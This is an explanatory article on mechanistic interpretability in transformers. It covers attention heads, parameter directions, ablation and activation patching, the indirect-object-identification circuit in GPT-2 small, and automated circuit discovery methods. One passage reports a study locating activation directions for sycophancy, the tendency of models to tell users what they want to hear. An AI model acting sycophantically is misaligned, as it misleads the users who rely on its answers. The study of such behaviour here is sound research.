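# Using layers and attention heads to localise where a mechanistic probe should look in transformers

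## What are layers, attention heads and parameter directions?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The intermediate results of the calculation are called activations, and they differ from one text to the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights and activations what procedure a trained network follows. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

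A mechanistic probe is a measurement made inside a network to find out how it produces a behaviour. There are far too many possible measurements to try them all, since a researcher could alter the weights in any combination. But a transformer is built from standard parts. It is a stack of layers, each with its own set of attention heads. If a behaviour depends on only a few of these parts, a researcher can probe those and ignore the rest. Whether this works depends on what the parts are and what it means for a behaviour to be "in" one of them.

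### The parts of a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector that the model keeps and updates at each token position. Every later part of the model reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to the stream by adding a vector to it. The added vector stays in the stream unless a later part cancels it.

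A *layer* consists of a set of *attention heads* followed by an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call a feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between token positions. The MLP transforms each position separately. It multiplies the position's residual stream vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. L5H3 means head 3 of layer 5.

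Written as arithmetic, one layer with H heads does this to the stream x:

```
x_mid  = x + head_1(x) + head_2(x) + ... + head_H(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)
```

Apply this layer after layer, and the final state of the stream is the original embedding plus the output of every head plus the output of every MLP. A last matrix, the unembedding W_U, converts that state into one score (a logit) per vocabulary item. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so the scores split up too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

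```
scores = embedding · W_U  +  (sum over all heads of head output · W_U)
                          +  (sum over all MLPs of MLP output · W_U)
```

Each head therefore has its own term in the score of each candidate word, which is the main reason heads are natural units to test. This is hard to see in the usual code, which joins the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the result is identical to running the heads separately and adding their outputs. A researcher can delete or replace one head's term without changing the other heads in that layer. The output of an MLP is also a sum, with one term per neuron, but a head also has a pattern of attention over the text that a person can look at directly, which a neuron lacks.

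The sum gives only direct contributions. Heads and MLPs in later layers read what a head wrote, so deleting that head changes their terms too. The sum also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block in a way that depends on the whole stream and so is not strictly additive. The architecture makes the contributions additive, but training need not have given each head a single job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that neurons, heads and layers often fail to match single, interpretable computations.

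Many recent models also depart from the plain design. In grouped-query attention, several heads share some of their matrices (Raschka, *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*). Domyn Edge, a small model from October 2026, has 32 heads but only 8 sets of the shared matrices, so an edit to one set affects four heads. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists more unusual designs. In Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers use a recurrent substitute for ordinary attention. GLM-5.4 sends each token through layers 27 to 54 twice, so "layer 30" refers to one set of weights but two sets of activations. Tencent's Hy4 keeps four residual streams in parallel. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. When there are several, learned matrices mix them between layers, and a head's output reaches the end of the model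 only through that mixing. Research on locating behaviours still relies heavily on the older design. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2 for its main experiments because it was the only model that all the earlier methods supported.

### Inside an attention head

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each map the stream at a position to a shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. These vectors are the position's query, key and value. To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i, and divides by a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights and multiplies the average by the fourth matrix, W_O, which expands it back to the size of the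 stream. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

The four matrices act only in pairs, which allows a simpler description:

```
W_QK = W_Q · W_K^T        match score(i, j) = x_i · W_QK · x_j^T / constant
W_OV = W_V · W_O          output(i) = sum over j of weight(i, j) · x_j · W_OV
```

The first product is the *QK circuit*, which decides where the head attends. The second is the *OV circuit*, which decides what the head copies from there. (In models with rotary position encoding, the most common kind today, the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the QK product also depends on the distance between the two tokens.)

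In the text "the cat sat", the QK circuit of a head that attends to the previous token might give match scores at "sat" of 0 for "the", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "sat". Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.02, 0.94 and 0.05, so the head's output is almost entirely the stream at "cat" multiplied by W_OV. If W_OV preserves the token's identity, the stream at "sat" now also contains the information that the previous token was "cat".

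Elhage and colleagues found heads that use such a record in small two-layer models without MLPs. If "cat" appears again later in the text, a head in the second layer, which they call an induction head, uses its QK circuit to match the current token against these records. It attends to the earlier "sat", because that position is marked "preceded by cat", and its OV circuit raises the score of "sat" as the next word, a prediction neither head could make alone.

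Treating a head as two circuits also explains some odd errors. In a one-layer model, a head may attend to an earlier "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit may convert "keep" into higher scores for both "mind" and "bay". This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but it must equally do so for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the OV circuit has no access to the word that is attending. Researchers can also probe the two circuits separately. If they record the attention weights on one run and hold them fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of the residual stream, and only the OV circuit is left to explain.

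### Parameter directions and activation directions

A model's weights, written as one long list, are a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A *parameter direction* is a vector of the same length that specifies how far to move each weight relative to the others. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) write the altered model's output on an input x as f(x, W + δv), where W is the original weights, v is the direction and δ is the step size. A direction that belongs to a single head is zero everywhere outside that head's four matrices, so choosing a head narrows the set of directions to search.

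*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced one of the simplest ways to obtain such directions, which is to train a model further on some task and subtract the old weights from the new ones. Adding this "task vector" to the original weights gives back the retrained model, while subtracting it makes the model worse at the task with little change on control tasks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as vectors in parameter space, partly because one such vector can cover a computation that several parts of the network share. Bushnaq and colleagues build their vectors from subcomponents, each of which is a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors r and w. When a subcomponent is applied to an activation x, it adds w to the output, scaled by how much of r is present in x.

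A direction in activation space is a much shorter vector than a parameter direction. In the residual stream, for example, it has the same length as the stream. In activation steering, a researcher adds it to the stream while the model runs, h' = h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. The added vector is the same for every text. Changing a weight matrix by ΔW instead shifts its output by x · ΔW, which depends on the input x. For a rank-one change, the shift is zero whenever x is orthogonal to r, the change's input-side vector. A parameter direction can therefore have no effect on most texts and a large effect on a few. Chrisman and colleagues used this property in a toy network that passes five input features through two hidden units. Their method recovered one parameter direction for each feature. Moving the weights along one of these directions mainly changed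 the outputs for inputs that contained its feature, but also slightly affected features with overlapping representations.

Weight directions and activation directions can be translated into each other, but imperfectly. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) calculate how a small weight change shifts a layer's activations on each text in a sample, then average the shifts into one steering vector. The average is accurate only to the extent that the shift is similar across texts. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a different obstacle. Suppose a layer computes x + F(x), where F is the MLP. Retraining the MLP's output weights can change this to x + 2F(x), but a linear adjustment to the layer's output scales both terms, giving 2x + 2F(x). Finding an activation direction for a behaviour therefore does not identify the weights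 that produce it.

### Three kinds of mechanistic probe

In many papers "probe" means only a classifier that reads activations. In the wider sense there are three kinds, and they support different conclusions.

- **Reading activations.** The standard tool is the *activation probe*, a small and usually linear classifier. As *Mechanist* (2026) defines the technique, the researcher trains it to decode a labelled property from an internal vector while the model itself stays frozen. It can show that the information is available at that place.
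- **Intervening on activations.** The researcher removes a unit's output (ablation) or replaces it with the output from another run (activation patching), and watches what the model does. This can show that the behaviour depends on the activation.
- **Perturbing or decomposing weights.** The researcher moves the weights along chosen directions, or splits the weight matrices into simpler pieces. This can show which weights do the work, and on which inputs.

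### What it means to locate a behaviour

The claim that a model does clock arithmetic "in" a certain head is a *localisation claim*. It could mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence. Information about the task may be *readable* from the head's output. The head may be *necessary*, so that the model fails without it, or *sufficient*, so that the model succeeds with little else. Or the head may be *specific*, which means that the task depends on it and other tasks do not.

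*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives a real example involving clock arithmetic, from tests of heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. To test readability, Quirke trained simple classifiers on the outputs of selected groups of heads. The classifiers identified the type of task with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93, but this doesn't show whether anything later in the model uses the information. To test necessity, he zeroed the five heads in the Qwen model that mattered most for clock problems. This reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5.

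Testing whether heads are specific to a task requires measuring how their removal affects other tasks. Quirke's measure, selectivity, is the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other. Zeroing the five clock heads damaged the worst-affected other task by 0.486, so their selectivity is about 1.39. The result can depend on which tests are used. L23H12 in the same model passed this screen as an arithmetic head, but when Quirke widened the tests to generated answers, the damage from removing it was not specific to arithmetic.

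To test sufficiency, a researcher keeps the unit and ablates everything else. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for small groups of MLP neurons by zeroing every neuron in a chosen set of layers except the group and some neurons that are always active. As a check, the experiment also zeroes the group. If the model still makes the same prediction, the prediction didn't depend on those layers, and the first result is not evidence that the group is sufficient. The result of a sufficiency test also depends on what replaces the ablated parts. Chen and colleagues note that the subsets of heads and MLPs that researchers call circuits usually pass when the rest of the model is set to activations from other inputs, which still carry a good deal of information. Many of these circuits fail when the rest is set to zero. Chen and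 colleagues use the word "sheaf" only for a subset that passes with the rest set to zero.

A unit can be sufficient without being necessary. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines three forms of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and looks for a few activation directions that carry each. For two of the forms, eight directions scored 0.86 and 0.98 on sufficiency. No form scored above 0.07 on necessity, where 0 means that removing the directions does no more harm than removing random ones, and 1 means that it does as much harm as zeroing the whole layer. The most likely explanation is that enough of the same signal exists elsewhere for the model to carry on without those directions. A unit can also be necessary without being sufficient. An induction head is necessary for the repetition it produces, but it cannot produce it without the previous-token head,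 which records the token that came before each position.

Even a head that is necessary, specific and readable may not hold the computation it is named for. The leading clock head in Qwen, L0H0, looked like a strong candidate because restoring its normal output at the positions of the question repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Quirke then copied its output from a time-addition problem into a matching time-subtraction problem to see whether the model would start to add. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying from a problem with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying general context from the other prompt and not an instruction to add. None of the heads tested this way transferred its operation cleanly. The test covered roughly 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and Quirke had no confirmed positive case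 of the same kind to show that the method would have detected such a transfer.

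## How much of a model does choosing a layer or head rule out?

If a localisation claim is right and the weights behind a behaviour sit in one head, we can count weights to see how much of the model the claim rules out. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, each head's queries, keys and values have 64 dimensions each, and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. Each of a head's four matrices therefore holds 768 × 64 weights, and each of an MLP's two matrices holds 768 × 3,072.

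```
one head     4 × 768 × 64               =    196,608
one MLP      2 × 768 × 3,072            =  4,718,592
one layer    12 × 196,608 + 4,718,592   =  7,077,888
```

The whole model has 124,439,808 weights, according to the online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*. One layer is thus 5.7% of the model and one head 0.16%. Choosing a layer makes the space of directions about 18 times smaller, and choosing a head makes it about 630 times smaller. (The counts for single units leave out biases and normalisation weights, which come to about 10,000 per layer.)

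The 144 heads together hold only 23% of the weights. The MLPs hold 46%, and nearly all the rest is in the table that turns tokens into vectors. Searching only the heads therefore excludes about three quarters of the model before any measurement. Choosing a single head still leaves 196,608 independent directions, too many to test one by one.

### Directions that leave a head unchanged

Some of those directions do nothing, because a head's matrices act only in pairs. A researcher can insert any invertible 64 × 64 matrix A between W_Q and W_K^T, followed by its inverse, without changing their product. The same goes for a matrix B between W_V and W_O:

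```
(W_Q · A) · (A^-1 · W_K^T)  =  W_Q · W_K^T
(W_V · B) · (B^-1 · W_O)    =  W_V · W_O
```

A and B each have 64² = 4,096 entries to vary, so 2 × 64² = 8,192 directions alter the matrices without changing the QK and OV products. Removing these leaves 188,416. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite a theorem that, outside a negligible set of weight settings, two attention layers that give the same output on every input can differ only by such changes of basis and by the order of their heads. There is therefore almost nothing else to remove.

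The inverse makes the exact path through weight space a curve, so a straight step of size ε along one of these directions still changes the product by an amount proportional to ε². GPT-2 also adds biases to its queries and keys, and these biases must go through the same change of basis as the matrices (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026).

Removing the redundant 4% of a head's directions narrows the search only slightly. The redundancy matters more when a researcher compares the results of two searches, because two directions can have quite different weights but the same effect. Comparing the changes they make to the QK and OV products is safer than comparing the weights.

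Rotary position embeddings remove most of the redundancy in the QK circuit. They rotate the coordinates of queries and keys in pairs, which puts a rotation between W_Q and W_K^T. A and its inverse now cancel only if A commutes with every such rotation. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves two free numbers per pair of coordinates, one for rotating the pair and one for scaling it. A head of width 64 therefore has 64 redundant QK directions instead of 4,096. The OV redundancy is unaffected, so a head of GPT-2's size with rotary embeddings would have 192,448 non-redundant directions.

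### Directions that a text does not use

The texts in an experiment narrow the search much further. The usual way to find out which weights matter on a text is to calculate a gradient, which gives the rate at which some measure of the output changes as each weight changes. The measure might be the model's loss, or the gap between the scores of two candidate words. For a matrix W that turns an input x into z = x · W, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, write the gradient as a sum with one term per token:

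```
gradient for W  =  sum over tokens i of  x_i^T · δ_i
```

Here x_i is the activation that W receives at token i, and δ_i is the backward signal, the sensitivity of the measure to each number in z_i. Each term is an outer product of two vectors and so has rank one. The gradient for a text of n tokens therefore has rank at most n, and its input directions all lie in the span of the text's activations x_1, …, x_n.

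Directions that read from anywhere else don't affect that text at any step size, because the shift x_i · ΔW is zero at every token.

A ten-token text gives each matrix in a head at most ten independent inputs. W_Q, W_K and W_V each map 768 numbers to 64, so at most 10 × 64 = 640 of the 49,152 directions in each matrix's weight space can affect what the head computes on that text. W_O maps 64 numbers to 768, so its limit is 10 × 768 = 7,680. The limit for all four matrices is 3 × 640 + 7,680 = 9,600, or just under 5% of the directions in the head's weight space.

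This saving shrinks as the sample grows. GPT-2 accepts inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, and 768 independent activations are enough to use every direction of W_Q, W_K and W_V. But activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the variation in a real network is never exactly zero in any direction. But where it is very small, the weights that read from that direction can change a lot with little effect on the output.

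In *AGZO*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gradient lies in a few input directions while fine-tuning GPT-2 on a sentiment classification task. They took the main directions of variation in the activations entering each matrix, projected the gradient onto them, and compared the projection with the full gradient. With ten directions, the cosine similarity was typically close to 1 across the layers, so ten input directions out of hundreds held almost all of the gradient.

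That makes the leading activation directions a sensible place to start, but a probe confined to them could still miss something, because a cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves nearly 10% of the gradient's squared length outside the ten directions. Large activations also produce large gradients, so this measurement is biased towards the largest components of the residual stream, which may be common to all text and have little to do with the behaviour in question.

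The backward signal narrows the search from the output side. If no later part of the model responds to some component of z, a small weight change that writes only to that component has no effect on the output. This argument is weaker than the one about inputs because it covers only small changes. A larger change can push later layers into a range where they do respond.

All of these savings depend on the sample, because a direction that no text in the sample uses may matter a great deal on other texts. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues suggest that training reduces this risk, because it often penalises large weights and so pushes weights that read from unused directions towards zero. The trained network then ignores unfamiliar variation in those directions. But this applies only to the weights as training left them. If a researcher adds a perturbation along an unused direction, the model will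 behave as before on the sample but may behave differently on texts that use that direction.

### When a direction crosses the boundary of a head

The counts so far assume that the direction of interest, d, lies inside the chosen head, with zeros everywhere outside that head's block of coordinates, V. Most directions do not. The captured share measures how far a direction falls short:

```
captured share  =  ||P_V d||² / ||d||²
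```

P_V d is d with every coordinate outside V set to zero, and ||d||² is the sum of the squares of d's coordinates. The share is 1 if d lies wholly inside the block and 0 if it lies wholly outside.

If a direction is spread evenly over the 12 heads of one layer, each head captures 1/12 of it, or 8.3%. Five heads capture 42%, and the whole layer captures all of it. If the 12 heads are in 12 different layers, choosing one layer captures no more of the direction than choosing one head.

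A probe confined to a head with 8.3% of a direction's squared length would miss the other 92%, even though a search that ranks heads could reasonably place that head near the top. Each head has only 0.16% of the weights, so a random direction would put on average 0.16% of its squared length in any one head. The 8.3% share is about 53 times that.

Real mechanisms may well be spread out like this. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026, the pieces of attention weights typically spanned several heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found small sets of heads that certain capabilities depend on, but keeping those heads and removing most of the others gave poor performance. Methods that split up one head's matrices, such as those based on singular vectors, return only directions with a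 captured share of 1, so they cannot reveal that a mechanism continues outside that head.

A weakness of the share is that it measures length in weight space rather than effect on behaviour. A short step in a sensitive direction can change behaviour far more than a long step along a direction that no text uses, which changes nothing. Even the relative lengths of two heads' parts are partly arbitrary, because one of the redundancies described above is rescaling. Multiplying W_Q by 3 and dividing W_K by 3 leaves the head's behaviour unchanged.

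Suppose a weight change has two parts of equal length, one in the W_Q of head 1 and one in the W_Q of head 2. Each head's captured share is then 50%. Rescaling head 1 as above doesn't change the function the model computes, but the part in head 1 must now be three times as long to have the same effect, so head 1's share rises to 9/(9 + 1) = 90%. If the direction is a gradient instead, head 1's share falls to 10%, because each weight in the enlarged matrix has a third of its former influence.

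*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) warns for this reason that rescaling can change how heads rank by gradient size. This also happens in models with rotary embeddings, because scaling a whole query or key doesn't interfere with rotating it. To test how much of an effect lies inside a head, a researcher can apply P_V d alone, then the rest of d alone, and measure the behaviour each time. The two effects may not add up to the effect of applying all of d, because later layers are nonlinear.

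### Heads that share weights

In GPT-2, each head has its own W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. *HydraHead* (2026) notes that modern large language models mostly use grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own W_Q and W_O but shares W_K and W_V with the other heads in its group. A model has to keep the keys and values for earlier tokens in memory while it generates text, so sharing them saves space. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both this saving and speed as reasons for the design.

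Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The configuration file on Hugging Face lists 32 heads per layer, each of width 128, but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. The weights that one head uses are:

```
W_Q   own                     4,096 × 128  =    524,288
W_O   own                     128 × 4,096  =    524,288
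W_K   shared by four heads    4,096 × 128  =    524,288
W_V   shared by four heads    4,096 × 128  =    524,288
total                                      =  2,097,152
```

The matrices in the configuration contain 8,030,261,248 weights in total. One head uses 0.026% of them, a much smaller fraction than in GPT-2, but choosing one leaves more than ten times as many directions to search as it does in GPT-2. Half of the head's weights, or 0.013% of the model, are not shared with other heads.

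Sharing W_K and W_V between heads makes no difference to a researcher who ablates heads by zeroing their outputs, as Bair and colleagues do, because each of the model's 1,024 heads still has its own output. But a researcher who changes a head's W_K or W_V also alters the other three heads in its group. Leaving those matrices fixed avoids this but limits what the probe can find. With W_V fixed, the head can pass on information from only 128 of the 4,096 dimensions of the stream. Changing W_O can redirect that information but cannot add anything that W_V does not read. Changing W_Q alters which positions the head attends to, within the limits of what the existing keys contain.

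In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy one component's weights from a specially trained model into the base model it was trained from, then measure how much of the trained model's internal signal for following instructions appears. For a head, they copy only the W_Q and W_O parts, leaving out W_K and W_V to avoid ambiguity where heads share keys and values. If the extra training had made its important changes in W_K or W_V, copying a head would not reveal them.

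A researcher who needs to change all four kinds of matrix can treat the group of four heads as the unit. The heads and their shared matrices hold 5,242,880 weights, or 0.065% of the model. Very few directions in this weight space are redundant. The heads share W_V, so they must all use the same change of basis for it, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows for rotations. The same applies to W_K. This gives 128² redundant directions for the OV circuits and, with rotary embeddings, 128 for the QK circuits, which leaves 5,226,368 non-redundant directions in the group.

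## How do experiments trace a behaviour to heads and layers?

To find which heads and layers contribute to a behaviour, researchers change part of the model's computation while it runs and measure how much the behaviour changes. These experiments differ in what replaces the original activation, how many parts change at once, and whether researchers run every test or estimate the results.

### A pair of prompts and a score

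Much of this work uses a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence in which one of two names occurs twice, and it should continue with the other name. Many experiments also need a second prompt that is almost identical but has a different answer:

```
clean      When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to  ->  Mary
corrupted  When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to  ->  John
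```

The usual measure is the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". If the clean prompt gives scores of 15.0 and 11.5, the difference is 3.5, so "Mary" is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". If the two scores swap on the corrupted prompt, the difference is −3.5. A head that raises both scores equally leaves the difference unchanged, so this measure excludes parts of the model that only predict that some name comes next.

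### Three kinds of ablation

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the head's output. *Zero ablation* sets it to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeroing heads and switched to *mean ablation*, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts.

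Mean ablation removes the information that varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant. Every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry that information. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. *Resampling ablation* replaces the head's output with its output on one other text, such as the corrupted prompt.

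Here are illustrative numbers for a head that copies the answer, all from runs on the clean prompt:

```
                                  Mary    John    difference
nothing changed                   15.0    11.5       3.5
head zeroed                       13.9    12.1       1.8
head set to its mean              14.3    11.9       2.4
head set to its corrupted value   13.6    12.3       1.3
```

Replacing the head's output with its mean removes its contribution in favour of "Mary", which lowers the difference by 1.1. Substituting the corrupted value also adds an equal contribution in favour of "John", so the difference falls by twice as much. Zeroing the output lowers the difference by 1.7 here, partly because later layers lose a constant they depended on. All three results come from the same head, so an effect size means little unless the researcher also gives the type of ablation.

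### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching can go either way between the two runs. *Noising* puts the corrupted activation into the clean run, as in the last line above, and tests whether the head is necessary. *Denoising* puts the clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the answer. (Researchers have also used denoising to trace where models recall facts.) Both effects are easier to compare as shares of the gap between the two runs, which is 7 in this example. If denoising the head moves the difference from −3.5 to −2.1, the shares are:

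```
noising     (3.5 - 1.3) / 7      =  31% of the gap lost
denoising   (-2.1 - (-3.5)) / 7  =  20% of the gap restored
```

Noising and denoising can also identify different heads as important. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with logic gates. Suppose unit C is an AND gate, which gives the right answer only if units A and B are both right. Noising A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all three units. Denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C is instead an OR gate, which needs just one of A and B, noising A alone has no effect because B still works, and only denoising finds both A and B. Transformers contain both AND-like arrangements, where a head depends on an earlier head, and OR-like ones, where two heads can stand in for each other.

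A successful denoising test also provides little information about earlier layers. The clean activation of a unit in layer 8 includes the effects of its inputs from layers 0 to 7, so restoring it can repair the behaviour while all the earlier units remain corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe what denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later unit, so it cannot show which of them use the head's output. Path patching restricts the change to one route, from a sending head to a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head or the final scores. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, it takes four runs of the model:

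1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Do the same for the clean prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sending head set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. The MLPs recalculate as usual. Save the input that the receiver gets.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved version, and measure the logit difference.

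Freezing the other heads blocks every route through a third head, leaving only the sender's direct effect on the receiver, including any part that passes through MLPs.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output, starting with the heads that directly affect the final logits. Replacing the output of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 with its value on a sentence with random names greatly reduced the logit difference. Doing the same to L10H7 or L11H10 raised it.

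The first three, the name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy what they attend to, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's OV matrix and converted the result into word scores. The name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and next for heads that affect those heads in turn. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups:

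| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
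| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Record at that word that "John" came before it |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Mostly copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

Further patching showed that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, which is the name to avoid, and to a lesser extent its identity. The researchers built sentences that reversed either the position or the identity, and patched in the heads' outputs from those sentences. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity, where each factor is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one.

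Three tests then compared the circuit with the whole model. F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit C when mean ablation replaces all the other heads, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M.

- **Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same set of heads K. The gap between F(C \ K) and F(M \ K) was small when K was random or a whole group. But a search that built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original 3.56.
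- **Minimality** requires every head to matter once some suitable set of others is gone. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

Faithfulness was the weakest of these tests. A simpler circuit with only 13 of the heads had a gap of 0.1 from the full model, smaller than the complete circuit's gap. Omitting the negative name movers probably helped, because leaving out heads that lower the score can offset the absence of heads that raise it. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups, showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

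Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned the correct name a second time, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a control sentence that repeated the wrong name instead.

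The 26 heads contain 5.1 million weights, or 4.1% of the model. Each head matters only at particular words, so the circuit covers just 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. That smaller figure does not narrow a search over weight directions, because a head uses the same weights at every position. The heads are also not enough on their own. The experiments left every MLP in place, and the model could not do the task when the researchers ablated all the MLPs after the first layer.

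### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, but a program can do the patching, usually on the connections between components. In the benchmark and algorithms below, an *edge* is a connection from one head or MLP to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which prunes the full network one edge at a time, working backwards from the output. It replaces each edge's value with the value from the corrupted prompt, then measures the KL divergence, which is a measure of how much the pruned model's word probabilities differ from the original model's. If the divergence rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge. When the task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15"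 with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects from gradients:

```
estimated change in score  =  (corrupted activation - clean activation) · gradient
```

This gradient is taken with respect to the activation, not the weights, and one backward pass computes it for every activation in the model. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore cover all the heads or edges. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the method to edges, which is known as edge attribution patching (EAP). Averaged over three tasks, EAP recovered the circuits from earlier studies better than ACDC did.

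That success was surprising because the estimates were poor. On one task, Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching and found an R² of only 0.27, so the estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. EAP also fails completely with KL divergence as the score, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, and its gradient there is therefore zero too.

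Gradients mislead most where the model's response is flat. Suppose a name mover chooses between two words, and its match score for "Mary" exceeds that for "John" by 5. Softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.993. On the corrupted prompt the gap is −1 and the weight is 0.269:

```
true change in attention weight                 0.269 - 0.993  =  -0.72
estimate from the gradient at the clean value   -6 × 0.0066    =  -0.04
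estimate from the average of five gradients     -6 × 0.0997    =  -0.60
```

At a gap of 5, a small change in the match score makes almost no difference, so the gradient is tiny, but a change of 6 redirects most of the head's attention. The last line averages the gradients at five evenly spaced gaps from 0.2 to 5. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used this idea to build EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, usually five, and averages the gradients over the blends. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Both methods found mostly the same heads and MLPs as exact patching, so Hanna and colleagues warn that high overlap with a known circuit doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

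Another approach learns a *mask*, which gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted values. Training adjusts all the numbers together to keep the model's output the same while switching off as many edges as possible, and rounding them gives the circuit. A mask can capture edges that matter only in combination, which single-edge scores miss, but it can also overfit. When Conmy and colleagues ran an early version, which masks whole heads and MLPs, on "reset" networks that lacked the trained model's ability, it could still partly optimise its score.

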